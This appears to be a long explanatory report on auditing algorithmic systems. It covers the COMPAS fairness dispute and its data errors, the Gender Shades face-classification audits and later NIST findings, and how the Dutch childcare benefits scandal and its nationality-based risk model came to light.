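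The conflict follows from simple algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its members who reoffend, and x the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its base rate, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x. Unless the score predicts perfectly, with x = 0 and y = 1, this rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is too, so the groups must have equal base rates. In Broward, however, p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants.

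Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies however the scores are produced, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's own estimates would not avoid the conflict.

### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem establishes which kind of equality a court should want. Kleinberg and colleagues say they make no recommendation, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. A judge has good reason to want a flag to be equally reliable for every group, but defendants who would not have reoffended can reasonably object if their group's risk of a wrongful flag is twice as high as another group's.

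How much that objection matters depends on what happens to flagged defendants. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives them a longer penalty. Among defendants who don't reoffend, the average penalty then differs between the groups by the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag meant 30 more days in jail before trial, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend about six more days there on average than their White counterparts.

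The reporters' tables do not include judges' decisions, so they cannot show how many people stayed in jail because of a wrongful flag. An analysis by the economist Bo Cowgill found that crossing from one COMPAS risk category to the next had some effect on what happened to defendants. This suggests the scores mattered, though judges also had other information.

The theorems also do not rule out a better score than COMPAS. The measures conflict less as predictions improve, and COMPAS's predictions were mediocre. ProPublica found that the risk category correctly ranked a defendant who reoffended above one who didn't 63.6% of the time. Northpointe's own validation study reported 68% and described 70% as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy.

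Longer criminal records did not account for the whole gap in false positives. Chouldechova found large differences between Black and White defendants even among those with few prior offences and a minor charge. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants before any adjustment, and 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and type of charge.

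### A mistake in the two-year sample

The debate had run for three years before anyone publicly identified an important mistake in the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the dates when defendants were scored. The reporters had stopped collecting criminal records on 1 April 2016, so they had two full years of records only for defendants scored by 1 April 2014. They correctly left out defendants scored after that date who had no new arrest, but mistakenly kept those who did.

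This put 998 extra reoffenders into a sample of 7,214 people. Without them, the share of defendants who reoffended within two years falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission who did the study independently of his job, recalculated the main figures:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
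| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

Correcting the mistake does not overturn ProPublica's headline result. The false positive rates stay exactly the same because they cover only people who did not reoffend, and the mistake added no one to that group. The false negative rates barely change because the extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the others.

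The correction does more to weaken confidence in the score itself, because about half of the White defendants with a medium or high score had no new arrest. It also widens the gap in predictive value from four percentage points to six. But the base-rate argument still holds. If White defendants had the Black group's predictive value and false negative rate, their false positive rate on the corrected figures would be about 26%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants.

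Northpointe had used the reporters' dataset for its rebuttal and missed the mistake too, as Barenstein points out.

### Age, race and a secret formula

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) criticised both ProPublica's regression and Northpointe's secrecy. They first tested Northpointe's description of its formula as a weighted sum in which each extra year of age lowers the score by a fixed amount.

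At any age, the lowest score should belong to someone with no criminal history and no other risk factors. If the guide's description of the formula were accurate, those lowest scores would fall in a straight line as age rises. In the Broward data, they fell quickly up to about age 33, more slowly until 50, and more slowly still after that. The same researchers report in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that Northpointe's representatives had since called the formula in the guide informal.

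This matters for the 45% figure because race and age are correlated in the data. If a regression gets the effect of age wrong, part of that effect can appear to be an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues object that ProPublica used a linear term for age, but its published regression sorts defendants into three age bands. Bands have a similar weakness, because a man of 26 and a man of 44 count as the same age, although COMPAS treats them very differently.

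Rudin and colleagues then estimated the part of the score that comes from age, subtracted it, and tried to predict the remainder using criminal history, with and without race as an input. Adding race hardly improved the predictions. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

They present this as a hypothesis, and it should be treated as one because their data included none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and none of the 10 on drug use. They expected those parts of the score to be closely related to race. Their work weakens the claim that the regression proved racial bias, but it cannot show what the missing items contribute.

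They also tested a rule that uses only age. It was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, because younger people reoffend more often and age is correlated with race. Anyone who regards unequal false positive rates as proof of bias would have to call this rule biased too, which some people would accept. But the result shows that the measure reveals little about how a score works.

Rudin and colleagues thought the more serious problem was that nobody outside the company could check a score. They found defendants who had long or serious criminal records but the lowest possible score, including a man with a record of cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery. Without the formula, they could not tell whether someone had entered his details wrongly or COMPAS had weighed them strangely. A prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, found an error on his COMPAS form after a parole board had turned him down.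 He could not get the decision changed, because he could not show that the error had affected his score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges keep using the secret scores in sentencing, with warnings.

Long forms make such errors likely. If staff got 1% of answers wrong, about three in four 137-item forms would contain at least one mistake. But many of these mistakes would not change the risk score. Northpointe, by then renamed equivant, said in its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items concern a defendant's needs and are not used to predict risk. Researchers had misunderstood this in a published paper.

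Rudin and colleagues argue that accurate prediction doesn't require secrecy. They report that simple models based on age and past crimes, which a judge could memorise, predict reoffending as accurately as complex ones on several datasets, including Broward County's. They grant that intellectual property protection encourages companies to develop products, but reply that academics have been willing to build such models at no cost to the courts.

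### Arrests stand in for crimes

All these calculations, including Northpointe's defence, treat a new arrest as a new crime. Police fail to identify many offenders. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some defendants the tables count as false positives probably reoffended without getting caught.

If police caught Black and White offenders equally often, undetected offences would make the rates less precise without necessarily favouring either group. If police caught one group more often, the base rates would be misleading. Suppose that 60% of both groups reoffend, but police arrest 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the White ones. The records would then show base rates of 51% and 39%, the same as in Broward County. The difference that Northpointe used to explain the unequal error rates would come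 entirely from policing.

Those numbers are invented, and the Broward records do not show whether anything like this happened. The real gap in reoffending could be smaller or larger than the gap in arrests. But the example shows why good calibration cannot prove that COMPAS is unbiased. Nobody in the dispute had a second measure to check arrests against, whereas the health score researchers had one for cost.

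Another drawback of using arrests from the same county is that they depend on local police and prosecutors as well as on defendants, so the results may not apply elsewhere. In a summary of later research on such datasets, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute warns that the data come from noisy measurements and individual judgements, and that computer scientists who ignore this may repeat those judgements in their own models.

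### What publishing the data made possible

ProPublica put its data and calculations online, so outsiders could check its audit as well as the algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues, by contrast, could not post their patients' records. Chouldechova used ProPublica's data to illustrate her theorem, Rudin and colleagues used it to investigate COMPAS's formula, and Barenstein used it to correct the sample. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the data to compare outcomes for Hispanic and non-Hispanic defendants, a comparison missing from ProPublica's error tables.

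By 2019 the dataset was perhaps the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness, according to Barenstein. Most researchers used the two-year files unchanged, so many studies included the extra 998 people. Barenstein also found that the reporters had dropped the last 756 people on their list when they built those files, for no apparent reason.

The files also exposed the defendants, because they contain real names and criminal histories, though this information was already public in Florida. Rudin and colleagues remark on the irony that anyone could look up these people's records while the method used to judge them stayed secret.

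### COMPAS ten years on

COMPAS is still in use and still disputed. CUNY's *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*, a teaching exercise in which students rework the numbers, lists a 2024 statement in which equivant defends the product against what it calls misconceptions. Rodà (2025) re-examines each side's evidence.

The most recent test comes from a New Mexico jail that uses COMPAS to decide how securely to house inmates. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), a draft report prepared for the jail, examined 40,170 stays between April 2021 and December 2024. The report measured misconduct in jail rather than new arrests, so its results do not show how well COMPAS predicts reoffending.

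Staff recorded at least one infraction in 9.9% of the stays that COMPAS had rated minimum security, 16.6% of those rated medium and 26.6% of those rated maximum. But people in the maximum group stayed almost three times as long as people in the minimum group, so they had more time to break a rule. Per 1,000 people over 30 days, there were 235 infractions in the minimum group, 240 in the medium group and 276 in the maximum group. Given a random stay with an infraction and a random stay without one, COMPAS rated the first higher about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. Severson notes that using only three security levels probably understates the accuracy of the underlying score.

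Severson describes COMPAS as one of the most widely adopted tools of its kind, used in hundreds of jurisdictions, though the sources for this claim are from 2009 and 2019. Equivant has published the factors in each risk scale but still keeps their weights secret. The jail's study was designed to compare the tool's performance by age and sex, and did not compare it by race.

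## How did Gender Shades test commercial face software without the companies' help?

ProPublica depended on county records to learn how COMPAS had scored people and what happened to them afterwards. Outsiders who test face software don't need such records, because they can supply photographs for which they already know the right answers. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested gender classification this way, checking software that labels a face as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, all sold the feature through an online interface, so any customer could send in a photograph and get a label back.

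Buolamwini (2019) recalled in *Written Testimony* to a US House committee that face analysis software once failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. One person's experience can't show how often software fails or for whom, so she and Gebru needed a large set of faces whose gender and skin type they knew.

### A test set of parliamentarians

The existing test sets had too few dark-skinned faces. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the people in two of them by skin type. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government set meant to be geographically diverse, and 86.2% of Adience, a set for testing gender classification. Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women. A 2015 US government test of gender classification used country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

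The researchers therefore built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had high shares of women in parliament, and their populations were towards either the darker or the lighter end of the range of skin colour. Government websites published the portraits under licences that allowed reuse. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set, while darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men each made up between 23% and 31%.

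Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and people who identify as Black have a wide range of skin tones. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk. It runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Three annotators, including the two researchers, labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist decided the final skin types. The researchers then grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. These broad groups reduce the effect of small labelling errors, which are likely when someone judges skin from a photograph. The scale is coarse for dark skin, since three of its six types can apply to people whom others see as White.

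The annotators labeled each member's gender based on name, title and appearance. They used only two categories because the services did, and none of the companies explained whether its labels referred to gender identity or biological sex.

Official portraits are easy for face software to analyze because people look at the camera in good light. The researchers expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

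### Who the software got wrong

Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through the services in April and May 2017. The table gives the share of each group that each service misclassified.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
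| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

(The paper calls the corresponding accuracy figures positive predictive values, but they are not. In a group that contains only women, every "female" label is correct, so the positive predictive value would be 100%.)

Microsoft's software was 93.7% accurate on these portraits overall, but it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors made by each of the three services.

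An overall error rate also depends on who is in the test set. If the four groups had the same shares as in IJB-A, the same software would have an overall error rate of 2.2% instead of 6.3% for Microsoft, and 5.1% instead of 12.1% for IBM. A company that tested only on a set like IJB-A could easily conclude that its product worked well for everyone.

Separate figures for gender and skin type would also have hidden part of the problem. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but nearly all of those errors involved women. It was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini told the House committee that error rates reached 47% for women with the darkest skin, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

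### Skin tone, country or hair?

The services might have been failing on poor photographs rather than on dark skin, because the two overlapped in the test set. Every member from Senegal and Rwanda was darker-skinned, and 96.9% of the European members were lighter-skinned. The European portraits also tended to have higher resolution, and those from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting.

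Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality explained the gap by looking at the 437 South African members, whose portraits were consistent and who included 91 lighter-skinned people. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of the darker-skinned women and IBM misclassified 33.1%, and neither made any errors on lighter-skinned women. There were only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so a true error rate of up to about 10% could have produced no errors. Even that rate would be far below the rates for darker-skinned women, so photo quality cannot explain the whole gap.

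The check does not prove that skin tone causes the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes or gender presentations that were rare in the companies' training data.

Later experiments on gender classification support that suggestion. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) describes one in which Muthukumar digitally changed only the skin colour in the parliamentary portraits. This had very little effect on the labels. However, the experiment used an open-source classifier, and the commercial services might have behaved differently.

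*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) tested IBM's service on a rebuilt version of the parliamentary set. The service correctly classified the gender of 92% of dark-skinned women with long hair but only 75% of those with short hair. Hair can't fully explain the differences in accuracy between groups, because they remained when a classifier had no information about hair.

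Such traits are hard to separate in a photo collection because people who differ in skin tone often differ in other ways too. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) instead used series of face images in which one trait changes step by step. According to *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021), this method revealed bias from gender, hair length, age and facial hair, but none from skin colour.

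The evidence is different for face recognition, which identifies people instead of labelling them. Buolamwini cited a government-backed study of 11 commercial systems in which skin reflectance affected accuracy more than any other factor the researchers examined. The systems were also slower to process darker-skinned faces.

Whatever the cause, the services misclassified darker-skinned women most often. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) reports that a follow-up on a similar dataset found the same pattern. But the cause matters to fixing the software. If short hair is the problem, adding thousands of photographs of dark-skinned women with long hair may not help much.

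### What a customer could not see

Buolamwini and Gebru had only black-box access, so they could not see how the companies had built their software. None of the companies' documentation mentioned training data. The researchers could show that public face datasets contained mostly lighter-skinned people, but could only guess whether the companies' private datasets did too.

Such software typically estimates how likely a face is to be male or female, then applies a cutoff to choose a label. The researchers could not see these cutoffs. Microsoft and Face++ returned only the label. IBM also returned a confidence score, which was near 1 for lighter-skinned people but often lower for darker-skinned women. Without the underlying probabilities, neither the researchers nor a paying customer could work out whether a different cutoff would have made the errors more even.

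The researchers knew least about how people used the software. The three services were components that other companies could build into their own products. The researchers tested them directly, as such a company could, which reduced the risk of breaking terms of service or computer-access law. But the test did not identify anyone who used the software or was affected by it, so it measured unequal errors but not harm. Harm would depend on whether the software was used, for example, to sort holiday photographs or to narrow a police search for a suspect.

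### Naming the companies

Buolamwini and Gebru gave the companies a chance to respond before publication. On 19 December 2017 they sent all three a version of the paper that named no company. The public version, which named them, came out on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference on 24 February. Security researchers who find a flaw in software similarly tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish. When Buolamwini announced her results, she also presented results for IBM's updated software.

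Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, examined whether this had made any difference. On 21 August 2018 they repeated the test with the same portraits and the same method. They added two companies that Gender Shades had not named: Amazon, because police were using its Rekognition service, and Kairos, a small face recognition company that had responded publicly to the original study. These are the error rates:

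| | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. Their software improved most for darker-skinned women, and accuracy fell for no group. Amazon and Kairos, by contrast, had error rates similar to those the named companies had a year earlier, and neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

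Raji and Buolamwini attribute much of the improvement to publicly naming several competitors at once, since no company wants to be the one that hasn't fixed the problem. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weak evidence for this because nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. The announcements from IBM and Microsoft are better evidence, since both companies mentioned Gender Shades when they released their updates.

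It is also unclear how far the improvement extends beyond these portraits. The researchers had not shared the test set with any company, but the paper described it in enough detail for others to rebuild it, as IBM did. A developer could tune its software to do well on such portraits without improving it much for other photographs. The re-test also left out any face that a service failed to detect, although failure to detect faces was the problem Buolamwini had first noticed.

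IBM's replica also showed how much the scoring rules matter. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but the re-test found 16.97%. IBM counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer.

IBM tried to fix the bias by building a more varied dataset, Diversity in Faces, from photographs that people had posted on Flickr under open licences. Those people had not agreed to have their faces used in face recognition research.

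### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the findings. Matt Wood, who managed AI at the company's cloud division, called the re-test misleading in a January 2019 AWS blog post, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

He objected that the researchers had tested the wrong feature. Rekognition has one feature that describes faces, including their gender, and a separate one that matches them to identities. Police use the matching feature to look for suspects, and errors in describing faces do not measure errors in matching them. *Note to Press* (2019), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, criticized almost all press coverage for confusing the two. *The New York Times* had made this mistake in 2018, when it headlined its report on Gender Shades "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy", although the study had not tested recognition.

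Buolamwini replied that both technologies analyse faces and need checks for bias, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. A group of AI researchers that included the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio agreed with her. They argued that bias in one system is cause for concern in the other, Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) reported. One signatory, Anima Anandkumar, had been a principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*.

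Wood also complained that the paper did not state its confidence threshold, the minimum score at which a user accepts an answer. Amazon told police to use 99%. IBM's figures show that a threshold can change the results a great deal, so the objection has some merit, but it assumes that customers follow Amazon's advice. The sheriff's office in Washington County, a Rekognition customer, told the news site Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." Buolamwini added that software can give a wrong answer a high confidence score.

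The complaint that the researchers had used an outdated version was weaker. Amazon improved the software in November 2018, three months after the re-test, so the researchers had tested the version customers were using at the time. Buolamwini asked how many customers had since switched to the new version.

Finally, Wood cited Amazon's own tests. On more than 12,000 photographs of men and women from six ethnic groups, the company found no significant difference in how accurately the new version classified gender. Amazon did not publish the photographs, and Buolamwini pointed out that nobody could judge the result without more information about them. In a separate test of matching, Amazon compared parliamentary portraits with a million other images and found no false matches at the 99% threshold. But a high threshold makes software miss more true matches, and Wood did not say how many the software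 had missed.

### From gender labels to face recognition

In December 2019, NIST, the US government's standards institute, provided better evidence on the matching question when it published results for 189 face recognition algorithms. It had 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, far more than any outsider could collect. When the algorithms compared photographs of two different people, false matches were between 10 and 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for White ones, depending on the algorithm. False match rates were often highest for African American women.

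Amazon was right that a gender test cannot measure errors in matching, but bias turned out to be widespread in matching too. NIST can test only the algorithms that developers submit, a limitation Gender Shades did not have. Wood wrote that nobody could download Rekognition to test it outside Amazon's cloud, but outsiders could still reach it through the customer interface.

In June 2020, during protests over racial equity in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its product until Congress passed a law on the technology. The protests were the immediate trigger, so it is hard to say how much the audits contributed. But Amazon shareholders had cited Gender Shades when they asked the company to stop selling the technology to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator,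 had cited it in letters to federal agencies.

Large disparities remain in the latest government tests. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, covers searches that compare one photograph with a gallery of about 350,000 people. A false alarm occurs when the software matches someone who is not in the gallery to someone who is. With one algorithm, false alarms were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and 19 times as common for West African women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so such large gaps are avoidable.

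NIST warns that these figures depend partly on who is in the gallery. The gallery held about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 Eastern European women, so the software had more chances to confuse one East Asian woman with another. If false alarms rise in proportion to the number of women in each group, this would explain roughly a threefold difference, a small part of the 200-fold gap. It can't explain the result for West African women, because the gallery held only about 11,000 of them.

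NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with tables from March 2025, explains that false matches occur even with excellent photographs, and that one possible cause is too few people from some groups in the training data. Bad lighting mainly causes the opposite error, in which software fails to recognise two photographs of the same person.

Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that the gaps had persisted in tests that compare one photograph with another. But in one round of NIST's tests of age estimation, a task closer to the one in Gender Shades, disparities were falling among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

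None of these tests measures what happens after an operator receives a match. By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been linked to face recognition errors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Police held one of the people arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The software had picked the wrong woman, but the police also had surveillance footage showing that the suspect was not pregnant.

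## How did the Dutch childcare benefits scandal come to light?

The Dutch tax office used a model to pick childcare benefit applications for extra checks. For years the public knew almost nothing about it, and parents could not test it the way anyone with an account and a few photographs could test the face software that Gender Shades examined. Outsiders learned about the model, and about the much wider injustice around it, from court files, an ombudsman's investigation, papers sent to parliament and records that a regulator demanded.

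The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study. Its share is up to 96% for low-income families and 33.3% for high-income ones, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). About 583,000 households receive this benefit, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The tax office pays the benefit in advance and works out the exact entitlement later.

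### Small errors, total repayment

A missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' own share, was enough for the tax office to reclaim everything it had paid. This became known as the "all or nothing" approach.

A hypothetical low-income family with childcare costs of €12,000 a year would have received 96% of that, or €11,520, and had to pay the other €480 itself. If it paid only half of its share and the tax office cut the benefit in proportion to the costs actually paid, the family would have had to return about €230. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it owed the full €11,520. A high-income family with the same childcare costs would have received about €4,000, so the same mistake would have cost it about a third as much.

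Parents whom officials suspected of acting deliberately or with gross negligence could not get a repayment plan suited to their means, according to the parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020). They had to repay the whole debt in 24 equal monthly instalments, which for the invented low-income family would be €480 a month. If they failed, the tax office could seize their car or force the sale of their home.

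Officials often applied this label without examining what a parent had done. According to Amnesty International, a parent already marked as a fraudster received the label automatically if they got more than €10,000 a year in benefits or were told to repay more than €3,000. Both invented families would have exceeded at least one of those limits.

Parents lost jobs and homes, and some marriages broke up. Dagblad010's *Kinderen toeslagenouders willen onderzoek naar uithuisplaatsing* (2026) cites official statistics showing that the authorities took more than 2,000 children from affected families into care between 2015 and 2022. Nearly 650 were still living away from home at the end of June 2022. The figures do not show how many of these children would have stayed at home without the debts. In September 2026 a group of them, supported by more than 300 children of affected parents, asked parliament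 for an independent inquiry into that question.

### Warnings inside the government

The Council of State, which advises on legislation, recommended a hardship clause in 2004, before the scheme began. The clause would have let the tax office depart from the standard rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused because it wanted the office to process a huge number of payments mechanically, and exceptions would slow it down. Parliament passed the law without the clause.

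The tax office then asked the courts to confirm its strict reading of the law. The Council of State, which hears final appeals in benefit cases, upheld that reading until 23 October 2019, so parents who appealed had little hope of winning, however minor their mistake. The parliamentary committee concluded that the law had never required such harshness and that the courts had neglected their duty to protect individual citizens.

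In 2013, news broke that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect Dutch rent and healthcare benefits, and ministers promised a crackdown. The tax office got €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it cut undeserved benefit payments by as much every year. It also set up a team known as CAF to catch organisers of large-scale fraud. When the team suspected a childcare agency, the tax office stopped the benefits of the agency's customers as a group, sometimes mid-year, before looking into any individual family.

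The social affairs minister, Lodewijk Asscher, had evidence of the problem years before the public did. In August 2013 civil servants told him that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who had believed advertisements for "free childcare" and did not know that such offers broke the rules. Over the next year he received letters from affected parents and people writing on their behalf, and at the end of 2014 he learned that the tax office itself had concerns about the all-or-nothing approach. However, the committee found that he never got a clear picture of how many parents the approach affected.

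### A lawyer, an ombudsman and two newsrooms

The scandal first became visible through CAF 11, the CAF team's investigation of a single childminding agency. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for parents in the case, obtained internal tax office papers through the legal proceedings. A lawsuit can expose such papers even if the parent loses, because the authority has to explain its decision to a judge. But court files were an unreliable source. The committee found that ministries sometimes withheld or delayed documents, both in court and in answers to parliament, to get the legal or political result they wanted.

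The National Ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about public bodies, published a report on CAF 11 in August 2017. It found that the tax office had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness. The office had unlawfully stopped a whole group's benefits and taken far too long to deal with objections.

This was strong evidence about one agency, and ministers did not treat it as a sign of a wider problem. Menno Snel, who became the state secretary responsible for the tax office two months later, regarded CAF 11 as an isolated case whose problems the office had solved or was solving. He testified that he began to doubt this only in March 2019. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, had advised in an internal memo in March 2017 that the office had wronged the CAF 11 parents and should compensate them, but the public did not learn of the memo until 2020.

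In 2018 the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws brought the story to national attention. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pressed ministers for answers and documents. In September that year the finance ministry sent parliament some papers in confidence. The data protection authority wrote to the ministry about those papers in November, and in December it received the documents it had asked for.

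The official account changed quickly once the government allowed wider inquiries. In November 2019, a cabinet-appointed advisory committee called the tax office's handling of CAF 11 "institutionally biased". In March 2020, reports by the same committee and the government's own auditors showed that the problems went well beyond that case. By then the Council of State had abandoned the all-or-nothing rule.

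Journalists kept finding errors in what ministers had told parliament. On 11 May 2020, *Trouw* reported that the tax office had engaged in ethnic profiling after all. The same day, the finance ministry sent parliament a correction to a progress report that was less than two weeks old (Ministerie van Financiën, 2020).

The parliamentary committee, which included Leijten, questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020 and reported on 17 December. It concluded that parents had not stood a chance for years, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. The government resigned in January 2021. The committee did not investigate the use of nationality in risk profiles, which lay outside its remit. Evidence on that came mainly from the data protection authority.

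### The regulator's long wait for an answer

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens began its inquiry after a tip in April 2017, when few people outside the affected families had heard of CAF 11. The informant reported that the tax office kept Dutch applicants' second nationalities in Excel files, and suspected that the office checked applicants without Dutch nationality more often than those with only Dutch nationality. The authority received a similar tip in July.

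That same month the tax office denied both claims in a letter to the regulator, saying that it had no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of its benefits division admitted that the letter had been wrong or incomplete. Despite its legal powers, the regulator had gone almost two years without an accurate answer about the office's use of nationality data.

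The Dutch data protection authority made more progress by visiting the tax office than by requesting written answers, which were still slow to arrive. On 25 April 2019 its inspectors went to the office in Utrecht, demanded documents, took statements from current and former staff and examined the computer systems. The authority asked for more information on 8 July and, after delays, formally demanded a reply by 20 September, according to an internal note, Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie op verzoek om inlichtingen inzake onderzoek Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens naar Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*. Inspectors made a second visit in January 2020.

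The July 2020 report found that the tax office had broken data protection law in three ways. It had kept the second nationalities of Dutch applicants without needing them, and had used nationality both in the risk model and to look for organised fraud. The authority judged the last two practices discriminatory as well as unlawful, because nothing justified treating applicants differently by nationality in this way. In December 2021 it fined the tax office €2.75 million. That month Ministerie van Financiën (2021) reminded parliament that the state secretary had endorsed the authority's conclusions.

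### What the documents show about the model

The tax office had used its "risk classification model" since 2013. Its staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, so an application scored higher the more it resembled past incorrect ones. The resulting scorecard gave points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare provider. The model converted the total into a risk score between 0 and 1.

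The model scored all of a month's applications, and staff checked the 100 with the highest scores by hand. The tax office also described the process slightly differently, saying that staff in principle checked every application that scored above 0.8 and then some of the highest-scoring ones below that. The two descriptions match only if few applications scored above 0.8.

Both the tax office and Amnesty call the model "self-learning". Amnesty describes a system that could change how it worked without programmers changing it. In practice, staff kept adding examples and retrained the model from time to time, producing a new scorecard each time. The regulator obtained eight scorecards dated between March 2016 and April 2019.

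A scorecard is easier to read than most modern AI models because it lists each indicator with its points, but the staff who checked the applications could not see which indicators had produced a high score. They knew only that the system had selected a family, so they could not tell a parent why or notice that citizenship had played a part.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The regulator published this part of the May 2018 scorecard, which gives 8 points for one value of the nationality field or for missing information, and minus 1 for the other value. The director of the benefits division stated that not being Dutch raised the risk, so non-Dutch applicants presumably got the 8 points. How much more likely they were to be checked cannot be calculated from the nine-point difference alone, because it also depends on the points for the other indicators and on how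 the model converted the total into a score. The director added that citizenship alone could never produce a high score.

The benefit system has a legitimate reason to consider nationality, because applicants without Dutch nationality must be living in the country lawfully to qualify. But no indicator in the model took account of an applicant's right of residence. The regulator found this use of nationality unlawful mainly because the tax office had treated citizenship as a crude sign of risk when a less intrusive method was available.

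In 2021 the Dutch government also defended itself by telling Amnesty that considering whether someone was a Dutch citizen did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty replied, convincingly, that sorting people into Dutch and non-Dutch is a distinction by nationality even if the model does not distinguish between other nationalities.

The tax office said it had used the citizenship indicator since 2013, but the regulator could confirm its use only from March 2016 because the office had not documented any earlier training. The indicator disappeared from the scorecards in October 2018, after training showed that it no longer helped predict incorrect applications. The tax office explained that better public information and an improved application form had reduced mistakes.

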